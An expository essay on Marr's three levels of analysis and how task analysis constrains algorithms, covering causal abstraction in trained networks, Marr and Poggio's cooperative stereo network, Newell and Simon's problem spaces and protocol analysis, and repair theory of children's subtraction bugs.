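# Marr's levels and task analysis as guides to the algorithms of trained neural networks

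## What are Marr's three levels, and what do they leave open?

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of explanation for systems that process information, such as brains, pocket calculators and computer programs. The computational level describes what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes the representations the system uses and the steps that transform them. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. The levels are named after David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973 to study vision by trying to program it. The version that people still cite comes from his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), published after his death.

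Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have since used the levels as a research strategy. They describe a task, work out which procedures could perform it, and check those procedures against behaviour and the brain. Researchers who study trained neural networks now do something similar. In both cases, the strategy's success depends on how much researchers can learn about a procedure from a description of the task it performs.

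Marr developed the levels because he was dissatisfied with the physiology of his day. Physiologists had found cells that respond to edges, and even cells that respond to hands, but he thought these findings described what cells do without explaining it. If somebody found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, we would know that it exists but not why it exists or how to build one out of simpler cells. Marr thought that if we understood a hand detector we could program one, and finding the cells had not enabled anybody to do so.

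### The cash register

Marr introduced the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register adds. Why does it add prices, and not multiply them? Because people already accept certain rules about what a bill should be, and Marr listed four:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
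- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In mathematics, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr wrote that they define addition, so addition is the right operation for the register to perform.

The four rules do not quite determine addition. A register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root also obeys them, yet it charges $1.26 for two one-dollar items. This is easily fixed by adding the uncontroversial rule that *n* items at one cent each cost *n* cents. If prices are in whole cents, only ordinary addition then satisfies all the rules. Marr's point stands, but constraints that look sufficient can allow more than one function.

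The whole argument from the rules of shopping to addition belongs to the computational level. Later writers often kept the "what" and dropped the "why". *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) set out to correct this reading. Its example is the neural integrator, a group of brainstem cells that helps to move the eyes to the right position. The cells receive signals that code how fast the eye is moving, add up this velocity over time, and send out signals that code where the eye should be. This integration is appropriate because of a fact outside the brain's wiring, namely that the position of an eye is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that factorised its inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place. The same fact helped theorists discover what the cells compute, because they could infer the function from the mechanics of the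 eye once recordings had shown velocity going in and position coming out. Bechtel and Shagrir add that Marr was too optimistic in expecting the relevant facts about the environment always to be so easy to see.

This leaves open how the register adds. It needs a way to represent numbers, and thirty-seven, for example, can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each representation makes some information explicit and the rest harder to recover. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals, or a power of two in binary. The choice also affects which procedures are practical, and multiplication is harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. Even after the representation is fixed, there are several possible algorithms. With Arabic numerals, the register could add from the rightmost column and carry whenever a column exceeds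 9, or it could count upwards from the larger number.

The same algorithm can also run on very different hardware. A child who adds column by column, carrying digits, may be following the same steps as the transistors in a cash register. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

### One function, many algorithms

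So many algorithms can compute the same function, and each algorithm can be implemented in many ways. An algorithm is underdetermined when the available evidence fits more than one, as it does for someone who knows only that the register adds correctly.

Describing a system at the computational level narrows down the algorithms it could be using, even if it doesn't single one out. *Levels of biological plausibility* (Love, 2020) illustrates this with sorting a list of numbers. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps those that are out of order. Quicksort picks one item, splits the others into smaller and larger, and then does the same to each part. Both sort correctly, so knowing the task doesn't tell us which one a system uses. But it does rule out every algorithm that fails to sort, and those far outnumber the ones that succeed.

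On a shuffled list of ten items, bubble sort needs up to 45 comparisons and quicksort about 24 on average. On a thousand items, the figures are close to 500,000 and about 11,000. An experimenter could therefore make a good guess at the algorithm by varying the length of the list and timing the answers, as Love proposes. This assumes that the hardware doesn't compare many pairs at once, which could make bubble sort look fast. There are formal results on how far measurements of this kind can go in general.

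Marr similarly matched kinds of evidence to levels. He thought psychophysics, the measurement of what people perceive as a stimulus varies, bears most directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for seeing depth with two eyes because of this kind of evidence, but kept the computational theory behind it. He was much warier of inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, at least until researchers know what information the neurons need to represent.

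Trained neural networks have recently made underdetermination harder to ignore in psychology. Psychologists long took the way people handle language and logic as evidence that the mind runs an algorithm that manipulates symbols by rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of this evidence no longer supports that conclusion, because modern neural networks behave similarly. The symbolic theory may still correctly describe the problem people are solving, while the mind may solve it approximately, using something closer to a neural network.

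### Where should an investigation start?

Marr wanted to start at the top level, with an analysis of the problem being solved. He thought that neurons alone could no more explain perception than feathers alone could explain how birds fly, because the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He argued that the computations behind perception depend more on the problem than on the hardware, so analyzing the problem is the quicker way to find the algorithm.

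Whether it helps research to begin with the task is an empirical question, and the record is mixed. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, accepts that this approach worked for fairly simple problems, such as working out where a sound comes from, but he thinks it failed for object recognition. Nobody found a useful computational description of that task, and the methods Marr proposed lost out to networks trained on large datasets. Pillow also points to discoveries that task analysis had not predicted, such as grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. These are fair points against a rule that one must *always* begin with the task, but they are a weaker argument against doing so when the task is easy to state.

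Bradley Love, the psychologist behind the sorting example, makes a different complaint in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (2015). He argues that computational theories are less constrained than they look, particularly those that describe behaviour as the optimal solution to a problem. When people's behaviour departs from the optimum, the theorist can revise the assumptions about the goal or the environment until some optimum fits. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, describes the same practice and reports that some critics see it as after-the-fact curve fitting, while others see it as an efficient way of finding out which problem people are really solving. Either view can be right about a particular study, depending on whether the revised assumptions go on to predict anything new.

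Love proposes instead to start at the algorithmic level and work outwards, because a candidate algorithm has implications that can be tested at the levels above and below. His best example concerns how people learn categories. In prototype models, a learner stores a summary of each category and compares new items with it, whereas in exemplar models the learner stores the individual cases. Psychologists had argued over the two for decades, and both fit people's choices in a classic experiment very well. Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love then scanned people's brains during the task and found that brain activity predicted moment-to-moment changes in the exemplar model's internal state better than those in the prototype model's.

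Here implementation-level data helped with a choice that behavioural data had left open, which is more than Marr expected of it. But the method assumes that a correct algorithm leaves a visible trace in brain scans, and a match between the two is still a correlation. Love also points out that nobody could have got the ideas of a prototype or an exemplar from looking at scans, so someone had to propose the candidates first.

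### How separate are the levels?

Marr and Poggio's 1976 memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, presented an early version of the scheme with four levels, which they called "nearly independent". *Vision* later described three levels that were "coupled, but only loosely". Marr took this to mean that researchers could make progress at each level without waiting for the others.

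Some philosophers, usually called mechanists, reject this. They hold that explaining a capacity means showing how organised parts produce it. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, treat a purely functional account of a mental capacity as a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structural detail missing. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, go further. They argue that the old division of labour, in which psychologists took the computational and algorithmic levels and neuroscientists took the implementation, rested on a mistaken assumption of autonomy. They replace it with many levels of organisation, from molecules to whole brain systems, each explaining the one above.

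Bechtel and Shagrir share much of this outlook but keep Marr's three levels because they think each explains something the others cannot. Facts about the environment explain why a function is worth computing, and a description of the neurons doesn't include those facts. The algorithmic level captures patterns of organisation that work in the same way whatever the parts are. Their example is a circuit in which two components inhibit each other. Models show that it can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen well below that point. This holds for a broad range of settings, and researchers can establish it without knowing what the two components are. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, however, that findings at any level can narrow the options at the others, since some algorithms, for instance, cannot run on the parts available.

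The two camps therefore agree more than their slogans suggest. Both accept that the kinds of explanation differ and that evidence about one should inform the others. The mechanists add a stricter standard for algorithms. Zednik quotes a version from David Kaplan and Carl Craver, under which the variables in a successful model must correspond to components or features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in it. A procedure that gives the right answers still fails this standard if nothing in the system corresponds to its intermediate steps.

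Other critics doubt that there are exactly three levels. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, points out that an ordinary computer runs a program in one language on top of another in machine code, and that each is an algorithm. He prefers to treat the levels as three kinds of question about any layer of a system, and leaves the number of layers as an empirical question. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) traces the scheme to engineering, where a designer first decides what a machine should do, then chooses a procedure, then builds it. The levels are easy to separate in a cash register because it was made in that order, but they may be harder to separate in the brain, which was not.

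### Trained networks and what interventions test

An artificial neural network is an odd case for this argument because people design part of it. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on its own number, called its activation. Activations change with every input. The weights change during training, when a program adjusts them in small steps to improve a score called the training objective, such as the share of correct answers or the accuracy of predictions. Engineers choose the objective, the data and the layout of the units, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network carries out. Working out that procedure resembles the problem Marr faced with the brain.

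One way to proceed is to record activations and see what they correlate with. But as brain researchers know, a signal can correlate with a behavior without helping to cause it. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) gives the example of a speedometer, whose pointer predicts a car's speed very accurately but plays no part in making the car move. An intervention, which changes an internal part of a system and observes the effect, can reveal that such a correlation is not causal. For example, pushing the pointer by hand does not speed up the car.

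Activation patching is an intervention of this sort. The experimenter runs a network on one input, stores some of its activations, and substitutes them for the corresponding activations while the network processes another input. Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test a candidate algorithm. It requires pairing groups of units with the algorithm's variables. The algorithm passes if changing the units has the same effect on the network as changing the matching variables has on the algorithm.

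Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network receives four binary digits. It should answer "yes" if the first two digits match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. The candidate algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. In the network, the two units for the last pair have activations max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃). Both are 0 if the digits match and one of them is 1 if they don't, so equal activations represent "this pair matches".

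A different algorithm also solves this task. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a procedure could read the digits from left to right, keeping a running answer that starts as "yes" and flips at each 1. It gives the same answers as the pairwise algorithm on all sixteen possible inputs, so you can't tell from the answers alone which algorithm produced them.

Patching can distinguish the pairwise algorithm from the rival that keeps a running verdict. The correct answer is "yes" for both 0011, where both pairs match, and 0101, where neither does. Suppose the network runs on 0011, but the two units for the last pair are given the activations they had on 0101. Under the pairwise algorithm, the first pair still matches and the last pair no longer does, so the answer should change to "no", and it does. If those units had held the rival's running verdict after the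 third or fourth digit, the answer would have stayed "yes", because the verdict at each point is the same for both inputs.

An algorithm rarely matches a large network perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network does what the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains this measure. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and an approximate one below that.

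A good score can still be disputed, because someone has to choose how units map to variables. The looser the rules for that choice, the more algorithms a network will count as implementing, a problem that Geiger and colleagues take seriously. The level of description also matters. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers disagreed about how small networks learn to add numbers on a clock face partly because they were comparing the networks at different levels of abstraction.

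## How did Marr and Poggio derive an algorithm for seeing depth?

Marr and Poggio's depth algorithm is a good example of how to get from a task to a procedure because they wrote down nearly every step, though they later abandoned the algorithm. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) thought their work was the first to follow a perceptual problem from the structure of the computation to predictions about neurons.

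### The correspondence problem

Our eyes see the world from slightly different positions. If you hold up a finger and close one eye and then the other, the finger seems to jump sideways against the wall behind it. The difference between a point's positions in the two eyes' images is called its disparity, which depends on how far away the point is.

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, broke the measurement of disparity into three steps: choose a location on a surface in one image, find the same location in the other image, and measure the difference between the two positions. A spot of light shone on the surface would make finding the same location easy, since it would mark the same place in both images. Normally there is no such spot, so we have to solve the correspondence problem of working out which part of one image matches which part of the other.

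Random-dot stereograms, which the vision scientist Bela Julesz introduced in 1960, isolate the correspondence problem. A computer makes one by filling a square with random dots, copying it, and shifting a central patch of the copy sideways. Each image alone looks like noise, but when one eye sees the original and the other sees the copy, the patch appears to float in front of the background or behind it. Neither image contains a recognisable object, so people must be able to match the two images without recognising objects first, which gave Marr and Poggio a well-defined task to analyse.

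Suppose each eye sees four identical dots in a row. Any dot in the left eye's image could match any dot in the right eye's, which gives 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and Marr and Poggio called the other 12 "false targets". Even if each dot must have exactly one partner, there are 24 ways to pair them all. People see the pairing that puts all four dots at the same distance. Another pairing matches the leftmost dot in one image with the rightmost in the other, and so on, which corresponds to four dots in a line receding from the viewer. That scene would produce the same two images, but people don't see it. Choosing between the pairings requires information that the images don't contain.

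### From facts about surfaces to rules for matching

Marr and Poggio took the missing information from two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and matter is cohesive, so it forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. *A Note on the Computation of Binocular Disparity* (Marr, 1974) analysed how the three-dimensional structure of the world constrains the computation two years before the network was published, so the constraints were not devised afterwards to justify it.

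The facts are about surfaces, whereas an algorithm has only images to work with. It therefore needs to match items in the images that correspond to definite places on a surface, and the brightness of a single point won't do. Marr and Poggio's example is a goldfish in a bowl. Light from the glass and light from the fish can reach the same point in the image, so the brightness there doesn't belong to either. A sharp *change* in brightness usually comes from the fish, the bowl or a reflection, and so has one physical position. They proposed to match edges, blobs and the ends of lines for this reason. For such items, the two facts become two rules:

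- **Uniqueness:** each item in each image has at most one disparity.
- **Continuity:** disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, because depth jumps only at the boundaries of objects, and these take up a small part of an image.

Mahowald and Delbrück, in *Cooperative Stereo Matching Using Static and Dynamic Image Features*, also list a compatibility rule, which allows dark features to match only dark features and light features only light ones. Marr and Poggio put this rule into the starting state of their network.

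In a random-dot stereogram, these rules are usually enough to find the right answer because matches are denser at the correct disparity than at wrong ones. Suppose dots fill a fraction *v* of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity every dot has its partner, so a fraction *v* of positions contain a match. At a wrong disparity two dots line up only by coincidence, which happens at a fraction *v*² of positions. If dots fill half the positions, the two fractions are one half and one quarter, and if they fill 5%, the fractions are 1 in 20 and 1 in 400. Correct matches therefore cluster at one disparity, as continuity requires, and uniqueness then excludes the competing matches, provided the patch is large enough for the difference in density to show.

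The rules have exceptions. Mahowald and Delbrück point out that uniqueness fails when one image feature combines points from two transparent surfaces. Månsson, in *The Uniqueness Constraint Revisited*, cites experiments in which people see more than one match for the same feature, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the uniqueness rule.

### Turning the rules into a network

All possible matches between the four dots fit into a grid. The rows are the dots in the left image, the columns are the dots in the right image, and each entry is the disparity that match would imply.

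| | Right 1 | Right 2 | Right 3 | Right 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left 1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Left 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Left 3** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Left 4** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each row contains all the possible matches for one left dot, which lie along a single line of sight from the left eye. Each column does the same for one right dot and the right eye. Uniqueness therefore allows at most one match in each row and each column. Matches with equal disparity lie along a diagonal, so continuity means that correct matches tend to share a diagonal.

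Marr and Poggio placed a processing unit, which they called a cell, at every position in the grid. A cell has the value 1 if its match is currently accepted and 0 if it isn't. Cells in the same row or column inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness, and cells on the same diagonal excite each other, which implements continuity. For two-dimensional images, each cell receives excitation from a small disc of neighbours at the same disparity, while inhibition still runs along the two lines of sight.

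All the cells then update together, over and over, by this rule:

*C*ₙ₊₁(*x*, *y*, *d*) = *σ*[ (sum of *C*ₙ over *S*) − *ε* × (sum of *C*ₙ over *O*) + *C*₀(*x*, *y*, *d*) ]

- *C*ₙ(*x*, *y*, *d*) is the value, after *n* updates, of the cell at horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and disparity *d*.
- *S* is the set of cells that excite this one, all at the same disparity.
- *O* is the set of cells that inhibit it, along the two lines of sight.
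- *ε* is the inhibition constant, which sets how much an active cell in *O* counts against the match.
- *C*₀ is the initial state. It is 1 wherever a dot in the left image could match a dot in the right image, false targets included, and 0 elsewhere.
- *σ* is a threshold function. It gives 1 if the total in the brackets reaches the threshold and 0 if it falls short.

The four-dot case is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the dots' true disparity is 0, each cell receives excitation from all the other cells on its diagonal, and the inhibition constant and threshold are both 0.5. All 16 cells start at 1, so each has six active competitors, three in its row and three in its column, which together subtract 6 × 0.5 = 3. The initial state adds 1. Only the excitation differs from cell to cell, because some diagonals are longer than others.

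| Size of disparity | Cells | Excitation | Inhibition | Initial state | Net input | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | −3 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

After one update, only the four correct matches are still on. At the next update, each receives 3 from the others on its diagonal, 1 from the initial state, and no inhibition. Its net input is 4, so it stays on. Each false target gets no excitation, because every other cell on its diagonal is off. It receives 1 from the initial state, but the correct match in its row and the one in its column each subtract 0.5, so its net input is 0 and it stays off. Since no cell changes, the state is stable.

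The example is sensitive to the inhibition constant, however. If the constant is 0.4, the six cells with disparities of size 1 also stay on after the first update, and the network remains at ten matches. If it is 0.6, all 16 cells switch off. With no inhibition left, the initial state switches them all on again, and the network alternates between these two states forever. So the rules determine which cells should inhibit each other, but not how strongly.

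Marr and Poggio wrote that the network's stable states obey the rules provided the parameters are appropriate, and they reported that for random-dot stereograms it converges over a fairly wide range of parameter values. In 1978 Marr, Palm and Poggio used probability theory to work out the network's long-run behaviour for suitable parameters and starting states. The general case was much harder. Sejnowski (1991), in *David Marr*, recalls that those who tried to analyse the equations concluded that they were as difficult as Conway's "game of life", a grid of cells whose simple rules produce very complicated patterns.

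The physicist John Hopfield found a simpler argument in 1982. The stereo network's connections are symmetric, meaning that two cells always excite or inhibit each other equally. Any such network can be given an "energy", which is low when cells that excite each other are on together and high when cells that inhibit each other are. If cells update one at a time, no update can raise the energy, so the network must eventually settle. (This guarantee doesn't cover the flickering example, because all its cells update at once.) The network can still settle on a wrong answer, as it did when it got stuck with ten matches.

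### How well did it work?

Marr and Poggio tested the algorithm on random-dot stereograms, where the dots can serve as the items to match, so they didn't have to find edges and blobs in real images, which they described as laborious and delicate work. They used seven layers of cells, one for each disparity from −3 to +3, with a threshold of 3, an inhibition constant of 2 and an excitatory disc five cells across. On a stereogram with dots in half its positions, the network's initial state was disordered, but after 14 updates it showed the hidden shape, a stack of squares at different depths like an upside-down wedding cake.

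With the same settings, the algorithm solved stereograms with densities from 50% down to less than 10%, though more slowly as the dots became sparser. For very low densities, Marr and Poggio had to let the threshold vary with the average activity in the network. The disc covers about 20 cells, so at a density of 5% a correct match starts with about one active neighbour. Adding the 1 from the initial state gives a total of about 2, which is below a threshold of 3. With the adjustable threshold, the network recovered a square at 5% density and filled in the empty areas between the dots. People see a cleaner shape in the same stereogram than the algorithm finds.

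Other tests varied the hidden shape. The network recovered a circle, an octagon and a triangle, and kept the circle and the octagon distinct. In another stereogram, the two images matched perfectly at the border of a square but less and less towards its centre, where they were unrelated. The centre seems to shimmer when people look at it, and in the network it never became stable. The similarity is suggestive, but a network with no consistent matches to find could easily be unstable for reasons unrelated to human vision.

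These results show that the rules are sufficient to recover depth from the stereograms Marr and Poggio tried. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary scenes, because the way random-dot stereograms are made nearly guarantees that they satisfy the rules.

### What did the task fix, and what did the authors choose?

The task analysis gave two constraints, uniqueness and continuity. Given a grid with one cell for every possible match, it also determined which cells should excite each other and which should inhibit each other. Marr stressed that these connections follow from the problem, not from considerations about neurons or synapses.

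This made a practical difference to the network's wiring. Sejnowski notes that earlier models by Dev and by Nelson, both from 1975, had anticipated the network's simple design. In Dev's version, however, the inhibition ran straight out from the viewer, midway between the two eyes' lines of sight. That amounts to a rule that any direction contains only one surface, which is false, because someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom. Uniqueness forbids only that the same visible mark lie on both. Marr and Poggio thought that Dev's network apparently failed to give a satisfactory algorithm because nobody had first worked out what the computation required. They were judging a rival's work, but the difference in wiring does follow directly from their analysis.

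The network also only partly implements the continuity rule, which is that disparity varies smoothly. Its connections favour constant disparity, which Mahowald and Delbrück observe assumes surfaces parallel to the viewer. A slanted wall satisfies the rule but gets less support from the connections. Marr mentioned that one could add excitation between neighbouring disparity layers, which would help, but the basic version doesn't include it.

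Marr and Poggio chose the rest of the algorithm, since the two rules do not require a system to represent every possible match at once or to reach the answer by repeated updates. A program could instead slide one image across the other, count the matches in a small window around each point, and keep the shift with the highest count. Marr and Poggio argued against this kind of method on the grounds that no single window size is right everywhere. They also held that local operations without repetition could not solve the problem satisfactorily. These arguments about which algorithms work well go beyond what the rules require.

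Marr and Poggio were also thinking about brains when they chose a parallel method. Their paper begins by noting that a digital computer of the time had about three connections per component, while the mammalian cortex has between 10 and 10,000. Many simultaneous local operations were demanding for such a computer but looked well suited to a nervous system. They called algorithms of this type "cooperative", because local interactions produce an orderly global result. Julesz had already suggested that human depth vision works cooperatively, and had illustrated the idea with an array of magnets joined by springs. Marr and Poggio therefore took the general form of their algorithm partly from his hypothesis, and used the task analysis to work out how to wire it.

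Engineers have since built the same basic design in different forms. Mahowald and Delbrück made analogue chips that match two one-dimensional images in real time, and found that the collective method tolerates mismatched transistors. *A spiking neural network model of 3D perception* replaces static images with streams of electrical pulses from special cameras, and the simple cells with units that also fire pulses. According to *Event-based Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024), cooperative networks remain popular for such cameras because they run on efficient brain-inspired hardware. Marr's distinction between algorithm and implementation would lead us to expect that one algorithm can be built in such different ways. It also means that an algorithm's success on a neuron-like chip is poor evidence that neurons use it.

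### What it predicted about the brain

If the visual system uses the network, physiologists should find many cells sharply tuned to different disparities, each responding in much the same way whether the matched item is an edge, a blob or something else. The cells should form layers, stripes or columns by disparity. Cells with the same preferred disparity should excite each other, and cells with different preferred disparities should inhibit each other along the two lines of sight. The pattern of inhibition is the most distinctive of these predictions because it follows directly from the uniqueness rule, although Marr and Poggio allowed for slight deviations from it.

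The network needs many disparity layers, but according to a rival proposal, the visual system has only three broad pools of cells, for points nearer than where the eyes are aimed, points farther away, and points at about the same distance. Marr and Poggio pointed out that with only three narrow pools the false targets would almost disappear, but a viewer would have to move their eyes across a surface to see its depth. A cooperative network would then have few false targets to remove. Marr and Poggio thought most physiologists favoured many sharply tuned detectors, but they did not find the evidence decisive and believed that only physiology could provide a clear answer.

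Marr and Poggio say in their paper that the problem it addresses is "not directly related" to how the brain extracts disparity, and that the relevance of cooperative algorithms to early processing in the brain "remains an open question". In his working paper, Marr also left open whether the visual system uses a simpler serial method that scans for matches. Within three years, Marr and Poggio (1979) had proposed a different algorithm for human vision in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*.

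## How does task analysis turn a problem into a candidate procedure?

Marr and Poggio started from facts about surfaces. A puzzle has rules to analyse instead of physics, and people can talk while they solve it. In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell used both the rules and what people said to study how they prove theorems, play chess and solve arithmetic puzzles. They set out the possible states of a problem and the steps between them, then predicted how a solver with limited memory would get from start to finish. Next, they recorded people thinking aloud and wrote a program that reproduced the recording.

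### Searching a problem space

A problem space consists of the states a solver can be in, the operators that lead from one state to another, and the goal. In a puzzle, a state is what the solver knows at a given moment, and an operator is a step such as adding up a column.

One of the puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the solver has to find the digits for the other nine letters. There are 9! = 362,880 possible assignments, and trying them all at five a minute would take about 50 days without sleep. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, so they must rule out nearly all the assignments without trying them.

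Simon and Newell's explanation is that people work on the most constrained column, the one whose digits they can narrow down furthest. The table numbers the columns from the right.

| Column | Sum | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 5 = T | T is 0, and 1 carries into column 2. |
| 5 | O + E = O | Adding E leaves O unchanged, so E is 0 or, with a carry, 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. |
| 2 and 6 | L + L + 1 = R and 5 + G = R | Column 2 makes R odd and column 6 makes it greater than 5. E is already 9, so R is 7. |
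| 3 | A + A = 9 | 9 is odd, so column 2 must carry 1. A is 4. |
| 2 | L + L + 1 = 17 | L is 8. |
| 6 | 5 + G + 1 = 7 | G is 1. |
| 4 | N + 7 = B, carrying 1 | Of the remaining digits 2, 3 and 6, only N = 6 and B = 3 fit. That leaves 2 for O. |

The answer is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. A solver who works in this order never has to guess, so they can replace each letter with its digit and don't have to remember failed attempts. This suits people because, by Simon and Newell's estimates, they take one step at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need five to ten seconds to store a symbol in long-term memory. People fill in the letters in roughly this order, as expected of solvers with these limits who use the rule.

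This is weaker evidence about memory than it seems, because the puzzle itself largely fixes the order. A computer with an enormous memory would proceed in much the same way if it wrote down only what it could prove. Simon and Newell themselves argued more generally that the better people adapt to a task, the more their behaviour reflects the task rather than their own makeup, so their limits show only when a task strains them.

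The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, return to the position on the board, and then follow another line. A chess program called MATER instead kept a list of the positions it had reached and always continued from the most promising one, which seems much more efficient. But this requires remembering many positions, which people would take a long time to memorise. Chess doesn't require players to search the way they do, so a limit on memory is a good explanation for why they don't use MATER's method.

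### From a recording to a set of rules

Researchers need more than the order of a person's answers to find out which steps that person takes. The instructions for the DONALD puzzle, which Waterman and Newell (1971) reproduce in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, required participants to say whatever was on their mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet". If participants fell silent, the experimenter said "please talk". The transcript of such a session is called a think-aloud protocol.

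The researchers modelled one participant as a production system, which is an ordered list of if-then rules. The program finds the first rule whose "if" part is true of what it currently knows, carries out the "then" part, adds the result to its knowledge, and starts again. Three of the rules were roughly:

- If you know a letter's value, find a column that contains the letter and work through it.
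- If you want to know a letter's value, find a column that contains the letter and work through it.
- If there are letters left to find, choose one.

Here is how the start of the recording compares with the program's steps:

| Participant | Program |
|---|---|
| Notes that both D's are 5, so T is zero | The first rule finds D in column 1 and gives T = 0, with 1 to carry |
| Looks for other T's and finds none | The first rule looks for another column with a T and finds none |
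| Mentions the A's and the L's, then turns to R | The third rule chooses R |
| Says that two L's equal an R, and that with the carried 1 R must be odd | The second rule finds R in column 2 and works out that R is odd |

The match is close, but we should expect that because the researchers wrote the rules to fit this recording. The sample also lacks the rules needed to reproduce the participant's next step, going through column 2 a second time. A stronger test would be whether the same rules predict what he says about a new puzzle.

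Waterman and Newell acknowledged that analysing protocols was still "an informal art", in which investigators used the material however it suited them. They were building a program to analyse protocols by fixed rules, partly to make the analysis more objective.

Marr distrusted this style of research because he thought it could easily degenerate into writing programs that copy behaviour without explaining it. Cooper and Peebles (2015) quote and dispute this criticism in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*. They reply that Newell and Simon did say what problem people are solving, which is to find a sequence of operators that turns the current state into the goal. That is a description at Marr's computational level. Simon and Newell also agreed that matching the result isn't enough. They said that we don't understand a magic trick just because we can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat.

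But the method needs someone to supply the problem space. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the organisers want to arrange the pairings so as to play as few matches as possible. Each match eliminates one player, so every draw takes exactly 108 matches and the organisers don't need to search for the best one. Someone who thinks of the problem as a choice between all the possible draws would have far too many to search. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people arrive at one representation or another. The choice of representation matters for researchers too, because if they analyse a task in terms of the wrong states, they will propose the wrong candidate algorithms.

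### What mistakes reveal

Mistakes can help distinguish between candidate algorithms when correct answers can't. Suppose a child gets 35 for 42 − 17 instead of 25. The child may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that 7 − 2 gives 5 and 4 − 1 gives 3. If so, the child should get 256 for 300 − 156, but should get 48 − 15 right because it needs no borrowing.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a faulty procedure of this kind a bug. Saying that a child has a bug means predicting which problems the child will get wrong and what digits the child will write. They distinguish bugs from slips, which are unintended, and they accept a bug only if it can generate the answers to an entire test, which makes it unlikely to be just a run of random errors. Their group used two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of children's tests and compiled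 a long catalogue of bugs.

A catalogue doesn't explain why children have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn called theirs an "ad hoc theory" because they had deliberately described the bugs in the most powerful language they could find, and a sufficiently flexible language can describe almost any mistake. Other researchers had modelled bugs by editing a correct set of subtraction rules, for example by replacing the rule for when to borrow with one that always borrows. Brown and VanLehn objected that the modellers had to choose each edit carefully, so their success was mostly due to the flexibility of the language.

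Repair theory was meant to be more restrictive. It assumes that a child has learned only part of the procedure, reaches a step they can't carry out, and improvises a repair. For example, a child working out 305 − 107 (which is 198) may know how to borrow but not what to do when the next digit is zero. The child turns the 5 into 15 and writes 8, but can't reduce the 0 in the tens column by one. If they skip that step, they get 208. If they take the one from the hundreds column instead, they get 108. The same gap in knowledge therefore leads to two different bugs.

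This also explains why children shift back and forth between bugs. VanLehn observed this "bug migration" and, in a 1990 passage that *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* reproduces, explained it as different repairs to the same gap. A researcher who looked only for a fixed faulty rule would see inconsistency, although the underlying procedure hadn't changed.

Brown and VanLehn also required that their theory not generate what they called star-bugs, procedures so absurd that experts agree no child would ever use them. This is a good requirement, because a theory that allows every possible mistake can't explain why children make particular ones, but it relies on the experts' judgement. Brown and VanLehn acknowledged inadequacies in the part of the theory that generates incomplete procedures.

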